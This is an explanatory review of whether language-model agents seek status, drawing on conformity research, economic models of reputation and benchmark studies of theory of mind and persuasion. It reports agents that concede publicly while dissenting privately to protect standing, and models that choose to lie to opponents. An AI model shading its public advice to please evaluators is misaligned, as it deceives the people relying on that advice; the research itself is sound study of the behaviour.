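# Status-seeking and strategic behaviour among language-model agents that model one another

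## What status, reputation and theory of mind mean for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model given a role, a memory of the interaction and the ability to speak or act in it. These agents increasingly work in groups, where other agents review their work, rank them and remember what they did. People in that position look after their standing, and sometimes say things in a meeting that they would not say outside it. Researchers can use social psychology and economics, as well as experiments on the models, to study whether language-model agents do anything comparable, and why.

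*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) examines debates between pairs of agents. In one, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model played an early-career academic who had to settle with a senior coauthor whether to submit a manuscript now or spend months on further experiments. According to the prompt, the senior coauthor would soon lead the junior academic's tenure committee and was known to be sensitive to junior faculty who rush into print. In the shared discussion, the agent eventually agreed to delay. In an off-the-record answer that the other agent would not see, it wrote that the team should secure priority in a competitive field, and added, "I conceded publicly to protect my tenure prospects". It had no instructions to please anyone or to win tenure.

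### Standing, and beliefs about beliefs

The model in this example counts as an agent because it had a role, kept a running record of the public discussion as its memory, and could add to that discussion. Its endorsement of delay was a *public statement*, an output that it had reason to expect other participants to see. Its objection was a *private answer*, an output that it had reason to think they would not see. A *public-private divergence* occurs when the two differ on the same question in the same context. The term is meant to leave open which output, if either, expresses a belief. A private answer is also text from the same model, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues decline to treat theirs as showing what the model believes.

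*Status* is an agent's position in a rank order based on the respect or competence that others grant it. This definition closely follows research on humans. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, borrows from organisational research the idea of a ranking by respect, and Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. Anderson and colleagues also distinguish status from power and financial success, though these are easy to confuse in practice. The senior coauthor in the example may have status, because the junior respects them, but also has power, because they control the junior's job, so an agent that gives way might be protecting its reputation or its salary.

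Status is also relative. In a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, reported in *Striving for superiority*, people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. *Reputation* is what others believe about an agent from its past conduct, whether or not the belief implies a rank, and it is not competitive in this way. In another version of the manuscript scenario, the senior coauthor has already praised the junior at a seminar as a rigorous scientist. The junior then has a reputation for being rigorous, which every member of a department could share.

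A *status incentive* is a gain or loss that depends on how others judge the agent, such as a promotion, votes or being chosen as a future partner. The tenure decision is one, even though the junior's potential gain is partly material.

To respond to such an incentive intelligently, an agent needs some *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. A first-order belief is about the world, such as "the paper is ready to submit", while a second-order belief is about what someone else believes, such as "the senior coauthor thinks the paper is not ready". The second-order beliefs that matter most for standing are about oneself, such as "the senior coauthor will think me careless if I press for submission". Agents in the same study also produced guesses about what others were hiding. One, playing the chair of a coalition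 of environmental groups, welcomed a colleague's public support "despite their likely private reservations".

The junior academic had little to infer, though, because the prompt stated how the senior coauthor felt about haste. Using a second-order belief that is given is easier than forming one from another agent's behaviour, and a model might be able to do only the first.

### Agreeing in public, agreeing in private

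Much of the vocabulary for the gap between public and private agreement comes from research on human conformity. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, placed 123 college students, one at a time, in groups whose other members were secretly working for the experimenter. They had to match a line with one of three others, and on 12 of 18 trials the rest of the group unanimously chose a wrong line. Under this pressure, the students gave the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of the selections, compared with less than 1 per cent for people judging such lines alone. Interviews afterwards showed that students could give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Some who had yielded said they had concluded that the group was right, while others had gone along so as not to spoil the results, or to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves.

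In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published the same year, Deutsch and Gerard named the difference. *Normative influence* is influence to conform with another's positive expectations, which usually means yielding to win approval or avoid ridicule. *Informational influence* is influence to accept what others say as evidence about reality. They reran Asch's task with some students face to face and others behind partitions, answering by push-button. Those face to face made an average of 7.1 socially influenced errors out of a possible 24, compared with 5.9 for those behind partitions.

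The gap is modest, but Deutsch and Gerard thought it understated the effect of anonymity because many students had not realised that the others could not identify their answers. The change was much larger when students behind partitions believed their group was competing to win theatre tickets by making the fewest errors. These students averaged 12.5 errors. Group membership had more than doubled their conformity, even though each error hurt the group's chances, and 7 of the 15 spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the others.

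*Compliance* means agreeing only in public, while *acceptance* means changing one's private judgment as well. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, traces his version of the distinction to experiments from the early 1950s. Schoolchildren under strong pressure to endorse a message conformed most in their essays, but their attitudes changed less than those of children who had more freedom. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, describe the usual view that compliance comes mainly from normative influence and acceptance mainly from informational influence. They cite an earlier version of Asch's task in which conformity was 43 per cent when people answered publicly and 12.5 per cent when they answered privately, compared with an error rate of about 1 per cent without group pressure. On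 those figures, most of the conformity was compliance and the rest was acceptance.

*Preference falsification* extends the idea of compliance to politics. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 for publicly misstating one's preference because of the social consequences one expects. Kuran, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, describes a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". This standard is hard for a language-model agent to meet, because even its confidential answer is generated from a prompt that describes tenure committees and senior colleagues.

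*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which members of a group misjudge what the others privately think, and it can arise when many of them conceal their views. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts that the social psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and that the term "pluralistic ignorance" appeared in a 1931 book he wrote with Daniel Katz. Katz had found that most white fraternity members he surveyed did not personally object to admitting racial minorities, but consistently voted to exclude them because they thought most other members objected. Two junior coauthors who both argue for delay while privately wanting to submit would make the same mistake about each other.

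### What would show status-seeking

An agent is sensitive to status if rank changes its behaviour in any way. For example, a model may move its answer toward that of a partner whom the prompt describes as a senior expert. This is *deference*, and it need not serve any purpose of the model's. Informational influence could explain the whole shift, since a label of expertise is some evidence that the partner is right. Deferring also does not raise the model's own standing unless someone in the group rewards it.

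An agent is *status-seeking* if it gives something up to raise its standing, in a way that varies with the audience, the value of standing and its beliefs about the evaluators. Anderson and colleagues reviewed evidence that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on the status others accord them, which gives some reason to presume that people have such a motive. Nobody can presume this of a language model, so the case that it seeks status has to rest on the pattern of its behaviour.

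The simplest way to test whether an agent cares about its standing is to vary who can see its answer. If it does care, it should answer differently when the people who judge it can see the answer, even with the same question and information. Deutsch and Gerard used partitions for a test of this sort. A difference alone doesn't show that the agent cares about its standing, because telling it to speak confidentially may also prompt a franker style of writing, whoever the audience is. If the agent does care, the difference should also be larger when the audience matters more.

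The second thing to vary is therefore how much standing is worth. An experiment by Kelman in the 1950s shows how this can interact with the audience. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation, then filled in attitude questionnaires under different conditions. When the speaker seemed to control rewards, the students' attitudes shifted only on the questionnaire they completed under the speaker's surveillance, whereas when the speaker seemed credible, the shift did not depend on surveillance. For the junior academic, the equivalent would be to compare a senior coauthor who decides on tenure with one who has no say in it. The gap between public and private answers should be smaller in the second case.

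Beliefs about the evaluators are harder to isolate, because in most scenarios, including the opening one, the senior colleague admires the same position they argue for. A sharper test separates the two, for example by using a senior coauthor who argues for delay but is known to respect juniors who argue back. A conformist agent, which habitually sides with senior people, will endorse delay, whereas a status-seeking agent, which wants this coauthor's esteem, should dissent, and more firmly in public than in private. The status-seeking agent should also act on its belief about the evaluator even when that belief is false.

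Finally, the agent should give something up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Bern with 210 participants and paid some of them for correct answers. Errors fell from 33 per cent without payment to 25 per cent with it, so a good deal of conformity remained even when it lost participants money. But a participant whom the group had persuaded would also have lost money, without choosing to. Franzen and Mader also found no convincing link between conformity and a measured need for social approval, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that participants gave up the money for approval. A sacrifice counts as status-seeking only if the agent has grounds to know what it is giving up, and stops giving it up when no one is watching or when standing is worth nothing.

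The criteria for judging experiments on language-model agents are the audience, the value of standing, the agent's beliefs about its evaluators, and what the agent gives up for standing. A study that changes only the rank labels can show that agents defer to rank, and one that changes only the audience can show that they behave differently in public and in private. Evidence of status-seeking has to combine several of these criteria, preferably in the same agent and on the same task.

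### Why a model might behave this way, and the role-playing explanation

Language models first learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which is full of differences in rank. Barkett gives this as the reason to expect that models might reproduce status hierarchies. A model that has learned from many accounts of committee meetings, job references and office politics has material for predicting both what a nervous junior colleague says in a meeting and what the same person says afterwards.

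Developers then usually train the model further on human approval. In the common method, people compare alternative answers, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. This can strengthen any behaviour that reliably pleases evaluators, including a tendency to work out what they want to hear. It is uncertain how far that tendency would carry over to a group of agents, because the evaluator in training is a rater or a user rather than another agent that can vote on the model's promotion, and because raters can mark an answer down for flattery.

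The third source is the prompt. Whoever sets up an agent tells it who it is, and the opening scenario gave the agent a career, a superior and a tenure decision. This suggests a rival explanation for much of the behaviour, which is that the model is playing a status-conscious character. A novelist who wants nothing from a dean can still write a lecturer who flatters the dean at dinner and complains about the dean on the way home. Similarly, a model could produce the junior academic's public concession and confidential protest because both suit the character.

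Role-playing is hard to rule out because a good portrayal would meet most of the criteria. A model convincingly playing a careerist would speak differently in front of the boss, try harder when more is at stake and pay attention to what the boss admires. Because the criteria describe only behaviour, meeting them does not show whether it comes from a disposition that the model carries from one role to another or from the role it is currently playing.

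An assigned role can also make an agent's public and private answers differ, even when its standing isn't threatened. In debates run by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, only one agent in each pair faced added social pressure, yet some of the other agents privately expressed doubts about positions they were defending. One admitted that its proposal was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". The researchers attributed this to commitment to the assigned role. Deutsch and Gerard's definition allows for something similar in people, because the expectations a person conforms to may be their own.

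Besides compliance, Kelman described *identification*, in which people accept influence to maintain a relationship that defines them, for instance by meeting the expectations of their role. They do this when reminded of the relationship, even if nobody is observing them. A language-model agent's prompt contains that reminder whether the agent is answering publicly or privately, so the role can affect both answers equally, and comparing them would not reveal its influence.

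Some experiments could still separate the two explanations. If the behaviour is a performance, it should weaken when the prompt drops the biography and leaves only the incentive, and it should disappear when the character does not care what colleagues think. A more general disposition should persist when the character changes, and should appear even when seeking status does harm outside the story, for example by worsening the agent's results on its actual task. A performance could do the same harm to anyone relying on the agent's public advice, since deployed agents also have roles and superiors in their prompts. The remedies would differ, however. Rewriting the role might be enough to stop a performance, while a disposition that appears across roles would call for changes in training.

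## What economic theory predicts for agents who care how others judge them

Economists usually assume that agents want others to think well of them, and work out what follows. Their models predict fairly precisely when an agent with this desire would hide its views, and what would make those views known. The models cannot show that a language-model agent has the desire.

### Esteem for what an act reveals

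*A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) analyses people who care about both their consumption and their social status. Status in the model depends on a person's predispositions, which others cannot observe and must infer from the person's actions.

Patel and Cartwright (2009), in *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs*, work through a special case about office hours. Each worker privately prefers some number of hours a day, *t*, between 0 and 20. Colleagues most admire someone who prefers 10, because they think of people who prefer fewer as lazy and people who prefer more as neglecting their families. A worker who puts in *h* hours, and whom colleagues take for someone who prefers *b* hours, has the utility

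U = −(h − t)² − E(10 − b)²

The first term is what the worker loses by departing from their own preference. The second is the esteem lost by seeming far from the ideal, and *E* is the weight the worker puts on esteem. If colleagues are unsure about *b*, the second term is replaced by its average over the possible values of *b*.

When *E* is small, workers shift their hours part of the way from what they prefer toward 10. At *E* = 0.25, someone who prefers 5 hours works 6.5. Colleagues know that everyone shifts their hours, so they correctly infer that a person who works 6.5 hours prefers 5. The worker still works the extra 1.5 hours because colleagues would assume that someone who worked 5 hours preferred even fewer.

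A larger *E* upsets this arrangement. As workers crowd toward 10, a small difference in hours comes to signal a large difference in preference. Moving slightly closer to 10 then buys more esteem, so they crowd in further. Orzach (2026), in *Conformity Concerns*, solves a version in which preferences have no upper or lower limit and the ideal is the group's average. Someone whose preference lies a distance *t* from the average acts at a distance *st* from it, where

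s = (1 + √(1 − 4E)) / 2

When people don't care about esteem, *s* is 1 and they do as they like. It falls to 3/4 at E = 3/16 and to 1/2 at E = 1/4. Above 1/4 the equation has no real solution, which means that any shading large enough to satisfy the people doing it would hide their preferences. Everyone then does the same thing, so an observer can't infer anyone's preferences from their actions.

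In the office example, where preferences have limits, conformity begins at the same threshold but need not include everyone. At E = 0.5, all workers who prefer between 7 and 13 hours can settle on exactly 10. A worker who left a minute early would gain almost no comfort, but colleagues would conclude that this worker's preference lay outside that range. The penalty for a tiny deviation is therefore large, even though the formula for esteem contains no jump. The norm also need not be the ideal. With E above 6, the group can get stuck at 20 hours a day, because anyone who worked less would look like the laziest type.

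### An honest adviser who fears looking biased

Bernheim put the desire for esteem directly into the utility function. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that similar behaviour can come from someone with no vanity. His example is a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but thinks the policy is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She wants good policy on those questions, so she has a reason to recommend affirmative action against her own judgment.

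In the formal model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the adviser gets a signal that is usually right. An honest adviser wants what the listener wants, while a biased one always wants the listener to lean toward 1. After the advice, the listener learns the truth and revises the adviser's reputation, and the two play a second round on a new question.

Suppose that the signal is right three times in four, that the listener initially thinks the adviser equally likely to be honest or biased, and that honest advisers report their signals truthfully while biased ones always say 1. By Morris's formulas, an adviser who says 0 is certainly honest. If the adviser says 1 and is wrong, the listener's estimate of the chance that the adviser is honest falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. It also falls if the adviser says 1 and is right, to 43 per cent, because a biased adviser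 is more likely than an honest one to have said 1. An honest adviser who sees a 1 therefore faces a trade-off, because reporting it helps the listener now but makes the adviser less likely to be believed later.

Morris proves that if the second round matters enough compared with the first, the first-round advice conveys no information. Honest advisers say 0 more and more often, so the listener infers less from it, and saying it falsely does less immediate harm. For biased advisers, saying 1 damages their reputation more and persuades the listener less. Eventually neither message conveys anything, so trying to look honest no longer distinguishes honest advisers from biased ones.

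Listeners may still benefit from tracking advisers' reputations, because doing so sometimes leads biased advisers to moderate their advice and may help listeners learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from less honest advice. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) also identifies circumstances in which reputation pushes unbiased experts the other way, into deliberately incorrect stances.

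The result depends on nobody being able to check the advice. If advisers could prove what they had seen, concern for reputation would keep them honest instead. Among language-model agents, a reviewer's opinion of whether a proposal is promising would therefore be more at risk of distortion than its report that a program fails a test, since another agent can run the test again. An agent that wanted only to be useful would face the same temptation if its group weighted its advice by its record. If it gave in, it would be sacrificing accuracy for standing, and would meet a behavioural definition of status-seeking without caring about status for its own sake.

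### Hidden dissent and sudden collapse

Morris's model has one adviser and one listener. When many people distort what they say at once, each also affects what the others think is safe to say. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used this effect to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly predicting the monarchy's fall but told close associates that the Shah would survive.

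Each person in Kuran's model has a private preference *x* between 0 (the government's programme) and 1 (the opposition's), and declares a public preference *y*. The person's utility is

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

*R* is the reputational benefit of the declared position, which rises with the share of others who declare it. *N* is the value of integrity, which falls as the public position moves away from the private one. Neither term includes the outcome, because no individual expects to change it. People with strong private objections find it hard to stay silent and will speak once a few others have, while other people wait until many more have spoken.

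Whether open dissent spreads through a group can depend on one person's threshold for speaking up. Suppose ten people privately oppose a policy. The first will say so once one other person has, the second once two others have, and so on up to the tenth. If nobody starts, all ten stay silent indefinitely. If a visitor objects, the first joins, then the second, and soon all ten are objecting. But if the second person had needed to hear three objectors rather than two, only the visitor and the first person would have objected. Before the visitor spoke, both groups would have been silent, so an observer who had only their public statements could not have told them apart.

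Kuran's own cases have the same structure. In one, open support for the opposition dies away if people expect it to be below 20 per cent, and grows to 100 per cent if they expect more. In another, 20 per cent of people want the opposition's programme in full, but open support stays at zero. Growing discontent makes a collapse possible but does not start one by itself. Once the conditions are right, a change in what people believe about each other can start it, including the news that many of them have been pretending.

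### When a dissenter should speak

A small calculation brings these ideas together. An agent disagrees with the view that seems popular in its group, and has to decide whether to tell one listener. Speaking truthfully is worth v = 1 to it, whoever is listening. If the listener holds the popular view, which has probability *p*, the agent loses c = 4 in standing. If the listener privately agrees with the agent, it gains g = 1. It speaks if

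v + (1 − p)g > pc

With these values the condition is 2 > 5p, so the agent speaks if it thinks *p* is below 0.4.

Suppose that *p* is really 0.25, meaning that three in four listeners privately agree with the dissenter. Speaking then has an expected benefit of 1.75 and an expected loss of 1, so the agent should speak. But the agent can only estimate *p* from public statements, and suppose its estimate is 0.7. The expected benefit is now 1.3 and the expected loss 2.8, so it stays silent. Other dissenters make the same calculation, and each silence removes evidence that would have lowered everyone else's estimate. As a result, the group may keep deferring to a view that only a quarter of its members hold.

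Public statements can mislead because the people who speak most are seldom representative of their group. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a study at Vassar College in which students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and faculty were also the most vocal.

If no one is listening, *c* and *g* drop out and only *v* remains, so the agent states its dissent. This is the simplest form of the public-private divergence, and higher stakes make it more likely. If *c* rises from 4 to 9, the agent speaks only if *p* is below 0.2, so even a dissenter who knows that the true value is 0.25 keeps quiet.

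A larger audience has a similar effect. The agent gets the satisfaction of honesty once, but gains or loses standing with every listener. With ten listeners instead of one, and *c* back at 4, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.22, again below the true value. This holds only when the agent expects to lose standing with each additional listener. If *p* were below 0.2, the agent would expect to gain standing with each one, and a larger audience would make it more outspoken.

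Studies of people fit the general pattern. Orzach cites an experiment by Braghieri (2021) in which public statements revealed less about private opinions when the topic was politically sensitive. He also cites one in which news of Donald Trump's popularity increased donations to xenophobic charities only when the donations were public. If the news had persuaded people that the cause was good, private donations should have risen too.

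### Better mind-reading can work in either direction

Concealment of this kind takes some theory of mind, but more theory of mind does not always mean more concealment.

A norm can form when the audience becomes more perceptive. Patel and Cartwright compared perceptive observers, who realise that workers shade their hours to win esteem, with naïve ones, who assume that anyone working 9 hours likes working 9 hours. Let λ be the weight workers put on the esteem of one group of observers, who are always perceptive, and θ the weight they put on the esteem of a second group, who may be perceptive or naïve. If the second group is perceptive, a norm of 10 hours can form when λ + θ is above 0.25. If it is naïve, λ(1 + θ) must be above 0.25. With λ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4, λ + θ is 0.5 but λ(1 + θ) is only 0.14, so the norm can form only if the second group is perceptive. Workers still shade their hours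 to please naïve observers, but a near miss loses them little esteem from someone who takes it at face value, so they have no reason to conform exactly. Agents that interpreted one another's remarks more shrewdly could therefore end up more uniform in public.

Thinking about why others say what they say can also correct a false impression of consensus. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* imagines a dictator with 30 advisers who punishes disagreement, sometimes with death. One adviser thinks the dictator's new policy is unsound but praises it in meetings, hears the others praise it, and concludes that they mean it. This is a mistake, because she knows why she is praising the policy and has good reason to think the others are in the same position. They would praise it whatever they believed, so she should suspend judgment about what they think.

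Suspending judgment may not be enough to make an agent speak. In the calculation above, an agent that treated agreement as a coin toss (p = 0.5) would weigh a benefit of 1.5 against a loss of 2 and still keep quiet. It needs positive evidence that others agree. An agent that had wrongly assumed a friendly audience would become more guarded as its estimates improved. More accurate estimates lead to openness only when enough others actually agree to make speaking worthwhile.

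### Revealing what others think

The most direct remedy is to supply that evidence, for instance by publishing the result of an anonymous poll. In the calculation, the dissenter speaks once they learn that *p* is 0.25 rather than 0.7. Kuran's model implies that the effect could be abrupt, with little change until expectations pass the tipping point.

Orzach extends Bernheim's theory to groups that are uncertain about both the facts and each other's preferences, and that learn by watching one another act. When concern for conformity exceeds a threshold of 1/4, the group eventually stops learning about either, because everyone's behaviour has become uninformative. Announcing what peers prefer can then make behaviour informative again for a while, but announcing the facts cannot, at least in the case Orzach solves, where the group's beliefs about the two are uncorrelated. While the facts are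 in doubt, people can make an unusual choice without revealing unusual preferences, because observers can attribute the choice to unusual information. Announcing the facts rules out that explanation.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in which students who learned their classmates' real attitudes to alcohol drank roughly 40 per cent less than students who learned only about the health risks. In a study in Saudi Arabia by Bursztyn and colleagues, which Orzach also cites, correcting people's beliefs about how many of their peers approved of women working outside the home increased women's work outside the home by 36 per cent relative to a control group.

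Orzach's model and the simpler calculation disagree about the effect of giving one agent information privately. In the calculation, only the agent's own estimate matters, so private information works as well as a public announcement. In Orzach's model, private information changes nothing, because the audience does not know about it and would interpret a departure from the norm as before. As partial support, he cites a study in which publicly shared information reduced drinking three times as much as private information did. It is easy to test both conditions with language-model agents by giving a poll result either to one agent or to the whole group. Even after a public announcement, the group in Orzach's model eventually returns to uniform behaviour if concern for conformity stays high.

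### When a powerful member speaks first

The order in which people speak also affects how reliable a consensus is. If a respected member speaks first, the next speaker may agree out of deference, and the third then hears two apparent supporters. Richardson, Davis and Keil (2023), in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, tested whether ordinary people expect this. Participants read about a five-person engineering team choosing between two model aeroplanes. The first member to vote preferred the yellow design, while the other four privately preferred the blue. Some participants read that the first voter was very popular, while others read nothing about popularity. Participants then predicted how each remaining member in turn would vote and what each would privately believe. In a second experiment, participants saw only that all five had voted for yellow, and judged for themselves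 which design was better.

Participants recognised that status and consensus can make a person's public vote differ from their private belief, and inferred that letting a powerful member speak early can produce a false consensus. How much they trusted the unanimous vote depended on how well they thought it reflected what the team believed. In an expanded version under the same title, Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025) added a third experiment that moved the yellow supporter to last place, to separate the influence of status from that of speaking order.

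People had seemed less discerning in earlier studies, where informants guessed the contents of an urn of coloured balls. Participants trusted a unanimous guess just as much when the informants had heard one another as when they had answered separately. Richardson and colleagues suggest that this task gives people little reason for suspicion, because the informants have nobody of higher status to defer to and nobody to please. A test of whether language-model agents discount a consensus should therefore describe who spoke first and why others might want to agree with that speaker.

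### Assumptions that may not fit a language model

All of these theories assume that people have a preference before the social pressure begins. Bernheim and Exley, in *Understanding conformity*, contrast theories of this type, in which preferences are fixed and only beliefs change, with theories in which the group changes the preferences themselves. A language model could easily be closer to the second type, since its prompt often includes the discussion so far, which may change its view as well as its willingness to state it. There may also be less to infer about a model's character than about a person's. If every member of a group is a copy of one model, and they know it, a statement reveals little about the speaker beyond what its prompt assigned.

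The theories also assume that the speaker values honesty. In the calculation, *v* is the dissenter's only reason to be candid in private. Training for honesty might give a model a similar value. Without one, *v* is zero and the theory makes no prediction about the model's private answers, which could depend on its role, the wording of the question or the last opinion in the conversation.

Finally, agents must value standing, either for its future benefits or for its own sake. Morris's adviser protects her reputation because she will give advice again to someone who remembers. Many language-model agents keep no memory between tasks and never meet the same partner twice. Reputation can benefit them only if later partners learn how they behaved, as happens in some repeated games. A model might still hedge and defer in a single anonymous exchange out of a habit learned from human writing, but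 changing the value of standing should then have little effect on that behaviour.

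## Whether language models track other minds and act on it

A language-model agent that manages its standing has to estimate how other agents will react, as a dissenter does before deciding whether to speak. It usually has only their words and actions to go on. The agent has to be able to say what another agent believes, and also notice that the belief matters and choose an action to suit it. Researchers have tested both abilities, and a model that is good at answering questions about beliefs can still be poor at acting on them.

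### Answering questions and acting on the answers

The classic test of theory of mind in children is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, someone moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models have been able to solve most such tasks for some time. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them and another in which it did at least as well as people on a broader set.

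These results are weak evidence. Ackerman also cites work from 2023 in which small, irrelevant changes to the stories made models do much worse, and notes that the tests are probably in the training data. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass, so a model may not need to represent a belief at all.

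Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, set models the same problems in two forms. In the first, the model reads a story and answers questions about who believes what. In the second, it has to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, it could put them there together, send Liam out, and then move Ava. Some goals are second-order, such as getting one character to believe something about another's belief. Six models each attempted 600 tasks, and the same tasks were divided among 40 people so that each was attempted once.

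On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the four stronger models had these success rates:

| Model | Answering the questions | Producing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The models scored almost the same on the questions, and the one that scored highest did worst of the four on the tasks that required acting. GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the human participants. It also completed 74 tasks whose question versions it failed, so the questions are not just an easier version of the same test. The newer models did no worse on second-order goals than on first-order ones. However, the characters in this world go wherever the model sends them without questioning why, so they are easier to fool than a colleague who noticed being steered out of a room.

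Ackerman's own test is a team game. The player reads about people moving objects between containers and going in and out of a room, then learns who will have to name the contents of one container. This could be the player, a teammate or an opponent, and a correct answer wins their team a point. Beforehand, the player can tell someone what is in the container or ask someone, which loses half a point, or can pass without penalty. The right choice depends on who knows what and which team they are on. Telling a teammate is worthwhile only if the teammate is mistaken or doesn't know.

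Ackerman tested 28 models, all released since May 2024, on 26 game scenarios. Ten people also played, which showed that the game was playable. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models matched people at judging what a teammate knew or believed, but none did notably better than chance at recognising their own ignorance, for instance after leaving the room while others stayed behind. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all the scenarios.

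There is some evidence that the successful models tracked beliefs. When they did not write out their reasoning, adding irrelevant events to a scenario had little consistent effect on their accuracy, but adding changes in what somebody knew or believed lowered it.

Written reasoning helped most when the right move was to say nothing. Without it, models tended to tell the person answering what was in the container, even when that person already knew or was an opponent. An agent with this habit would struggle to keep a private view out of a public discussion. Models that could reason first said nothing more often, but also lied to opponents more often. They were better at choosing when to lie, paying to mislead an opponent who had the right answer and leaving alone one who was already wrong.

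### Finding out what someone knows and wants

Ackerman's game gives the player all the information it needs in the text, but an agent in a working group may have to find out what a colleague thinks by asking. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a persuasion task to test this. People clearly beat OpenAI's o1 when the task required inferring the other party's beliefs and desires, while o1 beat people in a baseline version that required little inference.

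The 2026 study by Moore and colleagues repeated the task with o3, a later model. The persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target is missing four of the nine facts about these effects. If it learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's proposal. If it learns everything, it chooses a different proposal that the persuader doesn't want either. The persuader therefore has to choose which facts to reveal, which requires knowing what the target values and has already heard.

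In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values. When persuaders could see the target's knowledge and values, o3 succeeded 65 per cent of the time and people 22 per cent. When they had to ask about these, o3 fell to 6 per cent, no better than chance, while people succeeded 29 per cent of the time. In these games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, which was too many.

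The researchers then replaced the program with people. With the target's mind still hidden, o3 succeeded 51 per cent of the time against people playing an assigned role, compared with 34 per cent for human persuaders. Against people acting on their own values, the figures were 43 and 37 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the researchers had to exclude more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice did not match their values. Still, o3 was clearly no longer failing as it had against the program. The program would have accepted only 2 per cent of o3's attempts in the role-playing games, so o3 had not become better at choosing what to reveal. Human targets volunteered information, and they may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose.

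An agent can therefore win people over without working out much about them, so its popularity with an audience is poor evidence that it has modelled that audience. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the failure against the program could reflect a weak grasp of minds, but also trouble with planning over several steps or with such an unhelpful conversational partner.

### Anticipating someone who is anticipating you

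Economists describe strategic reasoning in levels. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to that, and players at higher levels respond to a mixture of those below them. Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, used this idea to estimate how deeply 22 models reason in games played once. They assumed that the share of choices made at level *k* is

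f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ) / k!

where τ is the average level. At τ = 1, about 37 per cent of choices are random, another 37 per cent are at level 1, and the rest are deeper. Each model played each of 13 games 30 times, and the researchers looked for the τ that best explained its choices, while allowing for some noise in how it acted on its reasoning.

The estimates of reasoning depth, τ, varied widely between games. For o1, τ was 4.74 in a purely competitive game but 0.14 in a mixed-motive game of the prisoner's dilemma type. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.08 in the competitive game, 3.55 in a cooperative one and 2.72 in the mixed-motive one. GPT-4o was between 0.6 and 1.7 in all three. These figures do not support treating a model's depth of reasoning as fixed.

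A low τ need not mean shallow thought, either, because the method assumes that a model cares only about its own payoff in the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, betrayal pays more whatever the other player does, so any player at level 1 or above should lean towards it. A model that often cooperated because it cared about the other player's payoff would get a τ near zero, however far ahead it had thought. Jia and colleagues also found that longer written reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions.

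*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used repeated games, which, unlike a single round, let a player learn about an opponent. In one game, the model was an employee who could work or shirk, and its opponent was an employer who could inspect or not. The employer was a program that adapted to its prediction of the employee's next move. To do well over 150 rounds, the employee had to consider what the employer predicted and how its own next move would change that prediction. This requires a second-order belief about oneself, though the belief is about one's next move rather than one's merits.

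Without a prompt to predict the employer's move, GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95 per cent of rounds and averaged 18.5 points. When it had to predict that move first, its average rose to 27.8. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 without being told to predict anything. Neither of the higher scores differed significantly from those of 67 people. The researchers also compared several mathematical accounts of each group's choices. An account in which players allow for their own influence on the employer's expectations fitted best for people, for GPT-5 and for GPT-4.1 with the prediction step. Without that step, GPT-4.1 looked more like a simple learner that repeats whatever has earned points, although even that account reproduced its play badly.

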